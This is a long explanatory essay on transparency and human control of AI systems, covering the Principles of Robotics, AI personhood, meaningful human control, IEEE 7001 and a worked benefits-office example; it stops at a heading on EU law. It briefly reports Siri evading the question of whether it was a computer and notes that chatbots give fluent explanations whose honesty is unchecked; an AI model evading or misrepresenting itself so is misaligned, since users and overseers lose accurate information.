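# Keeping AI Systems Under Human Control Through Transparency, and the Place of Transparency in Responsible AI Policy

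## How transparency is supposed to keep AI systems under human control

Transparency is a standard demand in policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Broadly, it requires whoever builds or runs an AI system to let people see that the system is a machine and how it produces its behavior. Supporters say that transparency protects consumers and builds public trust, among other benefits. Their most ambitious claim is that it gives people control, because those who can see what a system is and what it is doing can keep it doing what they want. An influential version of this argument developed in Britain from 2010 among robotics researchers and the lawyers and social scientists who worked with them. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, has been its most persistent advocate. The argument starts from the observation that people make AI systems.

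An artefact is something people build on purpose, which includes any AI system, from a robot to a chatbot. An AI system's machine nature is the fact that it is a manufactured machine and not a person, with the abilities and limits that follow. Transparency means honest information about a system and the causes of its behaviour, in a form the recipient can use. Human control means that identifiable people can set what a system does, notice when it does something else, and correct or stop it. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain what a system did and bear the consequences. Control and accountability are easy to confuse, and much of the argument depends on how one leads to the other.

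### The Principles of Robotics

In September 2010 two British public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science. The group drafted five rules, which the EPSRC put online in 2011 and the journal *Connection Science* first printed in 2017. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, give each rule in a semi-legal wording and in a looser one for the public. In outline:

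1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. People should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products. Their makers should follow design processes that assure safety and security.
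4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Nobody should design them "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and their machine nature should be transparent.
5. It should be possible to find out who has legal responsibility for any robot.

The group started from the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which require a robot not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Boden and colleagues thought these laws unworkable because no robot could foresee every way a person might come to harm. They also objected that Asimov's laws bind the robot, as if it were a person who could keep or break a rule, whereas real law has to bind the people who design, sell and use robots. They therefore wrote the 2010 rules for roboticists.

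Boden and colleagues found the fourth principle the hardest to phrase. It requires that anyone who owns or deals with a robot be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and learn what it really is and perhaps what its maker built it to do. Their commentary accepts that an impression of real intelligence is sometimes desirable, and that robot toys may give comfort and a form of companionship to people who cannot keep pets. The group suggested ways to lift the curtain, such as a visible bar-code or a register in which a parent could look up a toy's functions, but conceded that putting the rule into practice would need more thought.

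The commentary describes a fairly modest danger, in which someone grows attached to a robot companion and the manufacturer then announces that the robot has needs that cost money. *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016), published five years later, describes a larger fear. The funders had wanted to reassure the public, because they worried that Britain would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The participants, however, insisted that robots are not responsible parties in law and that users should not be misled about what robots can do. They agreed that the greatest moral hazard lay in the charisma of robots and in people's eagerness to invest their own identity in them. Such confusion would allow companies and governments to set up a robot as responsible for human lives, or even as a substitute for them. This is more serious than an owner wasting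 money on a house-sitter to keep a robot from being lonely, because an owner who blames the robot for damage it did no longer holds the manufacturer responsible.

The fourth principle therefore needs the fifth. Disclosing that a robot is a machine removes it as a candidate for blame, but the injured person still has to find the responsible human. Boden and colleagues pointed to the British register of car keepers as a model, and preferred it to the arrangement for dogs and cats, whose owners then had no duty to register. Bryson gives the example that a householder whose house is hit by a car can trace the owner from the number plate even if the car is empty, and should be able to do the same with a robot.

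The Principles have no legal force, and their drafters called them a living document. But in 2016 they became part of BS 8611, a British Standard on robot ethics that lists deception and anthropomorphism (treating a machine as if it were human) among the hazards of robots.

### Control by design and control by accountability

The 2010 group wrote about robots, while *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson and Theodorou, 2019) makes its case about AI of every kind. The paper defines intelligence as computation that turns perception into action, and AI as intelligence expressed by an artefact. This deliberately plain definition includes spellcheckers and thermostats, and it doesn't require any resemblance to a human being. The paper defines a moral agent as one that a society holds responsible for its own actions. Societies differ considerably over who qualifies,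 as their different ages for voting, marrying and going to war show. A system can therefore be highly intelligent without being responsible for anything.

Bryson and Theodorou argue that every feature of an artefact results from somebody's design decision. Designers can decide which parts of a system may learn, what information each part receives and which equipment it can operate. In their example of a driverless car, the navigation module may learn about congestion from other cars, but that learning never alters the underlying map, and neither the map nor the traffic model has direct access to the steering. Such restrictions make a system more efficient as well as safer, because a system that searches fewer possibilities uses less computation and learns faster.

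They describe in detail one engineering method, Behaviour Oriented Design, which Bryson developed. The engineer builds a library of separate skills and then writes a plan, which is a hierarchy of goals in order of priority. The system's action selector checks this hierarchy hundreds or thousands of times a second, so that the goals meant to keep the system safe always get attention first. Because a person wrote the plan, people can read it and watch which parts are active as the robot moves.

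The method suits systems whose priorities somebody has written down. Large language models, the programs behind current chatbots, acquire most of their behaviour by training on vast amounts of text and other examples, and contain no list of priorities for an engineer to consult or show in a diagram. A provider (whoever develops a system and offers it under their own name) can still restrict which files or software a language model can reach, which is control by design in Bryson and Theodorou's sense. Their remark that machine learning "doesn't make this difficult" is therefore safer as a claim about restricting a system than as a claim about knowing what happens inside it.

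No design excludes every failure, so Bryson and Theodorou argue that the law must also hold those who build, own or operate AI to account. They argue that this is possible even for very complicated systems, because companies are already accountable for the work of employees, whose brains are unreadable and who are sometimes careless or dishonest. Companies can show that they took proper care because they keep accounts, limit who has access to what, record their decisions and submit to outside regulators. Similarly, an AI developer can record the origin of the training data and each change to the software, with its author and the reason for it. It can also keep time-stamped logs of what the system received and did. A developer who cannot show due care should be liable for whatever the system does.

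They give car makers as an example of an industry that already works like this. They wrote that after every fatal driverless car crash so far, newspapers had shown within a week what the car had perceived, how it had classified it and what it was doing at the time. They cite no cases for this, and the claim covers only a handful of accidents in a heavily regulated industry. It does support the narrower point that keeping such records is technically feasible and that regulation can influence whether makers choose to keep them.

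Transparency helps engineers find faults and users understand what they are dealing with, and it supplies the evidence for holding somebody responsible. Bryson and Theodorou want enough information that "at least human accountability, and therefore control, can be maintained". They do not think this requires publishing all the source code, which can overwhelm people with information without making clear who was responsible. Nor do they aim for full understanding, since a society that insisted on it would achieve very little.

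They expected ordinary liability law to be nearly enough for this, at least in the United Kingdom, once people stopped being dazzled by the word "intelligence". They answered the complaint that nobody could check the work of every programmer in the world by saying that Apple already profitably vets the software that outside programmers write for the iPhone. They thought treaties were still needed because digital businesses operate across borders and can escape any single country's courts.

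### Why an AI system cannot take the blame

Accountability can produce control only if whoever is held accountable cares about the consequences. For this reason, Bryson opposes legal personhood for AI. Legal personhood is the status of holding rights and duties in law, which companies have as well as human beings. The question became practical in February 2017, when the European Parliament took up proposals that might have led to a category of "electronic persons" for autonomous robots, as Prescott and Szollosy (2017) reported in *Ethical principles of robotics*.

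Bryson starts from the claim that the law mainly serves to dissuade people from wrongdoing, though people tend to think that courts compensate victims. Bryson and Theodorou give the example of a murder. When the killer goes to prison, the bereaved person gets back nothing remotely like what they lost, yet feels that justice has been done. Punishment can dissuade because prison, fines and disgrace are painful to creatures with short lives and a need for company. Bryson (2018), in *How do we hold AI itself accountable*, observes that anyone can write a program that says "Don't put me in jail!", but the program will still lack the pervasive aversion to jail that humans have.

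On this view, corporate personhood works only to the extent that real people control the company and suffer when it does wrong, so companies are not a counterexample even though they are legal persons without bodies. The arrangement fails when the people in control don't suffer, as with a shell company, whose owners make the decisions while an empty legal entity faces the claims. An AI system with legal personality would be a shell company that anyone could manufacture. The members of the International Tin Council were protected in a similar way. Several states set up the Council as a separate legal person, and it ran up debts trying to control the tin market and became insolvent when the price collapsed. Its creditors got nothing from the member states in the English courts because their contracts were with the Council.

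If the law required makers to give each robot a fund or insure it, as a defender of electronic personhood might propose, some victims would be compensated. But the people who decided to release the robot would lose nothing beyond the fund. Shell companies are attractive because they limit losses in the same way.

Bryson and Theodorou predict that machines probably cannot feel punishment. The shell-company argument holds even if they are wrong, because the owner of a machine that could suffer could still make the decisions and leave the machine to be punished for them. Bryson also objects on moral grounds to building such a machine, because manufacturers sell robots and customers own them, and nobody should own a person.

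American state legislators have since reached similar conclusions, often in similar words. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, says that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that companies must not be able to shift the blame for a self-driving car's crash onto the car. A bill in Ohio would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities", bar them from owning property or running companies, and make human owners and developers liable, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. In California, since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously, subject to some exclusions, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The California rule does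 not address the philosophical status of AI, but it more directly blocks the excuse that worried the 2010 group.

Forbidding people to blame the machine does not settle which human should be liable. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that replacing human agency with a robot's can change how people attribute responsibility, that a robot's exact task within a larger system may be hard to identify, and that existing law may need further development. A developer, a hospital that bought the system and a nurse who relied on it may all be defendants, and each could still blame the others.

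### Control while a system runs, accountability afterwards

Accountability and control can each exist without the other, although Bryson and Theodorou state their goal as "human accountability, and therefore control". Control, in the sense of setting, noticing, correcting and stopping, happens while a system runs, so somebody has to see what the system is doing in time to act. Accountability comes later and requires records and someone who can be held legally responsible. For example, a firm may pay in full for damage done by a system that nobody could have stopped, and an operator may be able to stop a system easily but have no legal duty to do so.

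Liability can lead to control through deterrence. A firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to restrict what its system can do, test it and employ somebody to watch it. For this to work, the records must show what happened, the law must hold liable a person who could have acted differently, and the penalty must cost more than carelessness saves. The firm must also know how to make the system behave, since liability gives it only a motive to do so. Engineers have this knowledge for a car's brakes. When a provider cannot explain why its AI system acted as it did, the threat of a lawsuit may make it more cautious about releasing the system, or lead it to get better insurance, without giving it full control.

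Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, consider a military system that mistakes a civilian building for a terrorist hideout and attacks it. The damage is irreversible, so accountability has to be more than "the apportionment of blame". Those responsible must address the error, always use it to reduce later accidents, and make redress where they can. On this view, accountability improves control of the next operation but comes too late to protect the people in the building.

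The same authors want robots to be transparent while people are using them. They object that a manufacturer could satisfy the fourth principle with technical documentation on a website, which leaves the user to find, read and understand it. They define a robot as transparent if its user can request accurate, understandable accounts of its capabilities, its goals and its progress towards them, its sensory inputs, its reliability and any unexpected events. Their example is a care robot for elderly people. Patients who distrust it may go without treatment, and patients who trust it too much may go on relying on it after it has broken down. An unread manual would not help either group. However, they concede that too much information overwhelms people, and that for some robots, such as a companion for sick children, openness might reduce the trust that makes the robot useful.

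The experiments that Bryson and Theodorou cite in support concern users too. In a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, people who knew how accurate a piece of image-recognition software was could adjust how much they relied on it. In the Bath group's own work, a live display of a robot's plan gave observers a better idea of what it was doing and why. These experiments are about whether people understand a machine in front of them, and they do not test whether making firms answerable afterwards keeps their systems under control, which the argument depends on.

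### Objections to the fourth principle

The Principles had critics from the start, and in April 2016 a British AI society held a workshop in Sheffield to re-examine them. Contributors had to consider whether the Principles were true of robots, whether they covered enough, and whether they were useful in practice. Prescott and Szollosy record that the status of robots was "hotly debated", that the meeting adopted nine of fourteen proposed amendments and reflections, and that it agreed unanimously that the Principles needed revision through a thorough and inclusive process. Bryson, one of the organisers, wanted at least as much investment in any replacement as in the original, arguing that policy that is easy to change gives little direction.

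Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, makes two complaints. One is about what robots are. The Principles slide, he argues, from a fair description of most present robots to a claim about what robots must always be. A thing may be a tool and also belong to another category, such as companion, and nobody has shown that emotion or real intelligence is impossible in a machine. The other complaint is about what people see. The Principles presume that people will treat a robot as a tool provided that nobody misleads them. Prescott cites a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers of a crude animation of moving geometric shapes described the shapes as living beings, mostly persons. He also mentions Japanese owners who mourned their robot dogs. Putting the two questions together gives four possibilities, each with its own ethical problem:

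| | People see robots as tools | People see robots as more than tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots are just tools** | Deceptive design is the main risk, and makers and users carry the responsibility | People form bonds with machines, or worry about their suffering, however openly makers disclose what they are |
| **Robots have some significant mental capacities** | People may cause suffering without noticing it | People have to live alongside a new kind of being |

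The Principles, Prescott says, deal only with the top left-hand cell.

In a paper for the same workshop, Bryson replies to the complaint about what robots are. AI is indisputably made by humans, since an AI system is an artefact by definition. If somebody one day built an AI that changed what it means to be a machine, telling users about that changed nature would still comply with the principle. This is a good defence of honest disclosure, but it makes "machine nature" mean whatever the machine turns out to be. The principle can therefore no longer assure anybody that the thing in front of them is only a tool.

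Bryson also responds to roboticists who think robots need to deceive people, for instance to make lonely people feel less lonely. She argues that this is an empirical claim, and an unlikely one, because people become deeply engaged with fictional characters they know are fictional. If experiments did show that a robot had to deceive in order to help, there would be a trade-off to debate. Prescott agrees that a person can respond with real feeling to a cartoon or a robot without mistaking it for anything else. But he draws the opposite conclusion, that disclosure will be one influence among many on how people behave towards robots and that it may be naïve to expect it to be decisive.

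Prescott seems to be right on this point, and recent figures tend to support him. Fox News cites a survey by the marketing firm Fractl in which 22 per cent of users reported an emotional connection with a chatbot and 16 per cent had wondered whether the one they were talking to was sentient. A marketing survey is a weak guide to the exact proportions, but chatbots are not widely mistaken for anything other than software. This weakens some parts of the control argument more than others. A court can hold a manufacturer liable whatever the customer feels about the product. Control by the user is weakened more, because someone can know that a companion is a machine and still defer to it or be unable to bear switching it off.

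Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, splits the fourth principle into a ban on designing robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users and a demand that their machine nature be transparent. Collins finds both flawed because nobody has defined "deceptive", "vulnerable" or "machine nature". Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, also report trouble interpreting the Principles, even though Tom Sorell was one of the original drafters. They hold that deception requires an intention to create a false belief. By that definition, Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people, is not deceptive, because nobody intends its users to believe it is a real seal.

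Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, define deception by its effect on the person deceived, so it does not require intent. Some people with dementia come to believe that a therapy doll is a real baby, and will give up their own bed for it, although the toy maker did not intend this. If a robot's appearance and behaviour lead somebody to think that it cares about them, deception has occurred, and whether it is wrong depends on the likely harm to that person and to society. This test is more workable for a regulator because evidence of harm is usually easier to find than evidence of a designer's intentions.

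The word "vulnerable" is easier to define in law. New York's law of October 2026 covers everyone under 18, and forbids chatbots to produce content that could lead such a user to believe the chatbot "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions", as quoted in Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026). But the law has drawn the same complaint about undefined terms. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, told the Associated Press that several of its categories are broadly worded or undefined (*New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*, 2026).

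"Machine nature" is the hardest of Collins's three terms to define. A user who knows that a thing is manufactured still knows very little about what it can do, how often it fails or where it sends the audio it picks up. Bryson and Theodorou accept that what counts as transparent varies with the observer's identity, goals and obligations. A child with a talking toy and an investigator at the scene of a crash need different facts about a machine, and a rule that its nature should be transparent does not specify which facts to give to whom.

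## Deciding who needs to see what

A system that shows everyone all its workings becomes unusable, as Theodorou and colleagues warned, so someone has to choose what each person sees. The choice goes better if it starts from the decisions people have to make. The people responsible for an AI system can list everyone who must control some part of it, the decision each of them must be able to make, and what they would need to know to make it. They can leave out information that serves none of these decisions. If a decision has no information listed for it, the person assigned to it is responsible in name only.

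Suppose a city benefits office buys an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with little step-by-step instruction. The agent answers applicants by chat, asks them for missing documents, looks up city records and drafts a decision to grant or refuse the benefit, which a caseworker then signs. The software company that sells the agent is the provider, and the city is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The caseworker is an overseer, assigned to watch the system's work and correct or stop it. Refused applicants, caseworkers, the head of the office and a judge hearing an appeal all have a claim to transparency, but no single document would meet all their needs.

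Survey evidence supports starting from the decision. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), 94 builders and 56 people who work on AI policy. All three groups thought transparency important, but 53 per cent of builders said that current practice reflected their needs very well, against 28 per cent of users. Only 32 per cent of users, compared with 76 per cent of builders, knew of model cards, the documents in which developers summarise a model's training, test results and limits.

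What people wanted to know also changed with the task. The share of users who ranked the limits of a system's proper use among the three most useful things to know rose from 12 per cent when they imagined a low-stakes question to 44 per cent when they imagined one about their health. Builders who had to choose between AI models gave more weight to information such as audits and training data. Policymakers judged a chatbot's answer in both tasks, and their choices hardly changed. The survey included few policymakers, and it measured what people would like to see, which may differ from what helps them act. Even so, a job title seems to be a poor guide to what someone needs to know.

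### Meaningful human control as a test

Even a complete list of this kind can leave nobody in control, so it needs a test. The most developed one comes from the argument over autonomous weapons. Article 36, a campaigning organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and they meant it to apply also to cars, hospitals and other areas where basic rights are at stake.

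Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough to keep a system under human control. Someone whose job is to press a button when a light comes on takes part in the process, but may lack the information or the options to change its outcome. A caseworker who signs whatever draft appears on the screen is in much the same position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore set two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

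Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so that if the reasons had been different, it would have behaved differently to match. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The benefits office can look for the same fault by running pairs of claims that differ in one detail. Changing the applicant's income should change the draft whenever income matters under the rules, but changing only the applicant's spelling should not affect the outcome.

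The relevant reasons need not be the operator's. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules set by a public authority, whatever its owner thinks of them, and the benefits agent should follow the law on eligibility even if a caseworker thinks it ungenerous. Someone has to decide which reasons count before anyone can test whether a system tracks them. A system can also pass this test while serving bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The commander controls the weapon and is therefore guilty.

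Agents make tracking harder because they take so many small steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) separates immediate reasons for an action, such as a reason to brake now, from more distant ones, such as a plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A car can respond perfectly to the immediate reasons and still ignore the distant ones. The benefits agent might have a sound reason for every document it requests and still exhaust an applicant who is legally entitled to help.

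Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and a periodic look at the totals is too coarse to catch such a pattern. Baum and colleagues therefore want people to exercise more of their control before the agent starts. The person in charge writes down rules, values and when the agent must hand over to a human, then inspects the logs and revises the rules. A new employee would learn much of this from training and colleagues, but an agent cannot be relied on to do so. In the benefits office, the head of the office does this work and might decide that the agent must pass any chat that mentions eviction to a person. The caseworker sees only the draft at the end, too late to help with the conversation.

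Tracing means that the system's acts lead back to at least one person who meets two requirements. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders will make the important choices. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Each group meets only one requirement, so nobody is in control, although everyone means well.

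The condition also creates duties before anything goes wrong. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should check beforehand, personally or through others, that it will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Its designers should therefore make that check possible without undue difficulty. This gives a provider a more definite duty than being "open" about its product.

Both conditions contain vague terms. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that understanding a system could mean knowing how it usually behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic, and that the framework leaves this open on purpose so that it can fit different settings. Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons do not always favour one course of action. If the reasons for granting and refusing a claim are evenly balanced, tracking does not determine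 which decision the agent should draft. It seems right to give such cases to a person, but the caseworker then needs to see that the case was close, which a confident draft would hide.

The tracking and tracing test shows where control fails but does not produce a compliance score, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes. Public buyers usually want something closer to a score. In 2025, Suryana and colleagues applied the test to 103 Tesla users, looking for gaps between what the drivers expected and what the car did.

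### IEEE 7001

In *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, Winfield, Watson and colleagues (2022) tried to provide one. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that issues technical standards, approved the standard, IEEE 7001, in December 2021 and published it in March 2022. Theodorou and Wortham, from the Bath group, helped write it. An earlier paper on the draft, *IEEE P7001* by Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), begins its discussion of definitions with the fourth Principle of Robotics.

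The working group defined transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form meaningful to the recipient. Under this definition, the information can come from the system or its designers, so the designers' development records count as well as anything the system displays.

The standard divides stakeholders into five groups. End users need to know what the system is doing and why. The wider public, including bystanders, needs to recognise the system for what it is and know what data it collects. Safety certifiers need evidence that somebody has tested it properly, and accident investigators need a record of what happened. Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret that record and judge how the company was run.

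Each group has its own scale, from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the most that the working group thought achievable. Each level from 1 up describes a property, and an assessor decides only whether it is demonstrably present. Winfield and colleagues give shortened robot versions of the scales for end users and accident investigators. Their draft left level 5 undefined for end users, so the entry below follows the summary in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* by Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025).

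| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs |
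| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an open or industry format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if...?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but the levels for end users are separate, so a provider may offer the interactive guide instead of the manual. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed product of the time would already have, and deliberately set some higher levels beyond what engineers could then easily build.

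The investigators' scale separates knowing what a machine did from knowing why. Bryson and Theodorou cite driverless-car makers as an example of good record keeping. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* is less favorable, reporting that the cars carried only simple recorders. Makers often shared the data voluntarily, but it showed only what had gone wrong, not the cause.

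Before or during design, a buyer or maker can write a System Transparency Specification, which states the level of transparency each group will need and why. Once the system exists, an assessor can carry out a System Transparency Assessment, which records the levels the system reaches and the evidence for them. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the specification with a fictional robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals, and the assessment with RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear that talks through an internet chatbot, recognises faces and crawls.

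| Group | RoboTED, as assessed | Hospital vacuum cleaner, as specified |
|---|---|---|
| End users | 1 and 2: a manual for parents that covers the risks, and an online visual guide for parents and children | 1 and 2: a manual and an online visual guide |
| General public | 1: announces that it is a robot on starting up or waking | 1 and 2: looks like a machine, signals what it is doing, and shows where its sensors are |
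| Certifiers | 2: holds a toy-safety certificate, with descriptions of the system and its testing | 3: adds a simulation of the robot |
| Investigators | 2: keeps a time-stamped log | 3: also logs high-level decisions |
| Lawyers | 2: has had an ethical risk assessment | 4: keeps complete audit trails of quality, risk and ethics processes |

RoboTED's results are respectable, but they show that a pass can mean little. An earlier risk assessment of the toy listed the danger that a child would come to believe it cared about them. The toy meets level 1 for the public by announcing that it is a robot, and the parents' manual explains the danger, but the child may still believe the toy cares. If the toy told a child something harmful, an investigator could use a level 2 log to establish what it had heard and said, but the log would not show why it said it. The toy reaches level 2 only because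 the assessors assumed that its makers had accepted a recommendation to add a recorder.

The vacuum cleaner specification is the better example for a public buyer to follow, because the company explains why it left out higher levels of transparency. It says it omits them for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. A later auditor can check that reason, and can object if a new version does learn.

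### What the standard leaves open

A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups. Winfield and colleagues admit that a bare claim of compliance would therefore mislead, and want people to report the level for each group. They leave it to an ethical risk assessment of the particular product to decide which level is enough, so two competent assessors could reasonably demand different levels of the same chatbot.

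The people affected can help decide who needs to see what. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), participants rated a list of possible transparency measures and set a threshold, from 1 to 10, for how much of each was enough. Of these participants, 84 per cent considered human review of decisions essential, while only 24 per cent said the same of a general explanation of how the model works. Yet IEEE 7001 requires only that kind of general explanation for end users at level 1. A city could run the same exercise with its applicants and caseworkers before writing a specification.

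The pass-or-fail tests are also less objective than they look. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, reviewed the draft for the European Commission's research centre and complained that it used terms such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" without defining them precisely. They also scored how well it would support the European Union's proposed AI Act, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.75 for record keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for information to users. These are expert judgements about a draft standard and a draft law, but the order is informative. The draft was strongest on record keeping, which provides evidence after the event, and the reviewers found less in it about how people could control a running system or intervene in it.

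The "why" question has changed most since 2021, when Winfield and colleagues considered a robot that could answer it beyond the state of the art. Almost any chatbot now answers it fluently, so an assessor who checks only whether there is an answer will pass nearly all of them. The definition requires honesty, but somebody has to check for it. Winikoff and colleagues therefore ask how reliable a system's explanations are and what its makers have done to ensure this. They suggest, as one check, varying the supposed reasons in hypothetical cases to see whether the behaviour changes, as in the wolf-and-husky test.

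There is little evidence that anyone has used IEEE 7001 in practice. IEEE lists the standard as active and offers it as a free download. Soler Garrido and colleagues recommended that European standards writers look for ways to use parts of it, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it with a scope that covers chatbots. Winikoff and colleagues modelled their own scoresheet on it. These examples show interest from people who write standards and tools, but none is a published assessment of a system in service. There are also newer alternatives. ISO/IEC (2025), a specification on explanations from the international standards bodies, lists more kinds of people, including the subjects of AI systems, whereas IEEE 7001 has no separate group for the person a decision is about.

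### The benefits office, person by person

The standard is still useful to the city as a checklist and a common vocabulary if the city adds the column on decisions itself. The levels below, adapted from robots to software, are one defensible choice.

| Person | Must be able to decide | Needs to know | IEEE 7001 group and level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Whether to rely on the chat, ask for a person, send more evidence or appeal | That a machine is answering; which facts the office used; the reason for the outcome; how to appeal | End user 1 and 3; public 1 |
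| Caseworker | Whether to sign, change or reject a draft, or take over a chat | The facts and rules behind the draft and their sources; what is missing or finely balanced; where the agent tends to fail | End user 1, 3 and 4 |
| Head of the office | Which claims the agent may handle, when it must hand over, and when to switch it off | Test results by type of claim; known limits; complaints; how often caseworkers change drafts | No exact match; certifier 2 is nearest |
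| Provider's engineer | Whether to correct or withdraw a version | Which version ran, what it received and did, and what had changed | No exact match; investigator 4 is nearest |
| Auditor or regulator | Whether to approve the system, require changes or stop its use | The specification, the test evidence and the origin of the training data | Certifier 3 or higher |
| Investigator of a wrong decision | What caused it and what must change | A log of messages, record searches, drafts and edits, with reasons | Investigator 4 |
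| Appeal judge and applicant's lawyer | Whether the decision stands and who must answer for it | The investigator's findings; who approved what, and on what evidence | Lawyer 4 |
| Councillors and residents | Whether the city should keep the system | What it does, what data it holds and its overall results | Public 2 |

The caseworker has level 4 because asking "what would you have drafted if the rent were lower?" is a quick way to find out whether the agent is responding to the right facts. The investigator needs level 4 because an appeal against a refusal depends on the reasons for it. The reason for exempting the vacuum cleaner also doesn't apply to the agent, because the agent's behaviour is open-ended and much of it comes from training.

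The two inexact matches show where a standard based on outside stakeholders fits an office badly. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, divides the professionals who check a system into technical experts who trace errors, subject experts who judge whether answers rest on authoritative sources, and compliance officers who need an audit trail. In a small city, one person may do two of these jobs. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people moved between roles, including roles that were not their own. The table should therefore be organized by decision rather than by role.

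A table with a name in every row can still fail the tracing test. Suppose the provider knows that the agent often misreads the income of self-employed people, and expects caseworkers to notice. The caseworkers accept responsibility for the decisions they sign, but assume that the provider has dealt with such problems. The head of the office has seen only an average accuracy figure, which looks good. Nobody both understands the fault and feels responsible for it. To pass the test, the provider has to tell the head of the office and the caseworkers about the fault before the first claim from a self-employed person arrives, and the head has to be able to keep those claims away from the agent until the provider has fixed the fault.

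## Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

An applicant using the city's benefits chat first needs to know that a machine is answering. The fourth Principle of Robotics called for this disclosure in 2010 but did not specify who should tell people, when, or in what words. European Union law has specified most of these details since August 2026, and several American states have their own rules for companion chatbots.

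### The red flag proposal

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, proposed a general rule for telling people that they are dealing with a machine in *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), before chatbots worked well. He borrowed the idea from the British Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of every motor vehicle. Walsh concedes that the Act restricted cars more than safety required, and that the railways profited from it. But he thinks people had a right to a warning while they were still getting used to a dangerous technology. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1896, and a rule for AI might also be temporary.

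Under the proposal, designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. Walsh compares the first part to a 2004 Californian law that lets people display toy guns in public only if the guns are clear or brightly coloured, so that police officers do not mistake them for real ones. The second part is meant to catch accidental confusion. It applies even when the other party is a machine, because someone who sends a bot to negotiate for a car wants it to distinguish the dealer from the dealer's bot.

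Most of Walsh's examples concern cars. A driver following an autonomous car in fog could leave a smaller gap, knowing that the car ahead can detect the road by radar. At a crossroads, the driver could assume that the autonomous car would wait its turn. Labeling the car as autonomous is useful in both cases because the driver already knows how such cars behave. A user learns much less from a label on a chatbot, since chatbots differ widely in what they get right.

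Walsh also complained that Apple's voice assistant, Siri, would neither confirm nor deny being a computer when asked. The paper ends with an imagined recorded message that warns callers they are about to deal with an AI bot and lets them press 1 for a real person. European law now requires the warning but not the option to reach a real person.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

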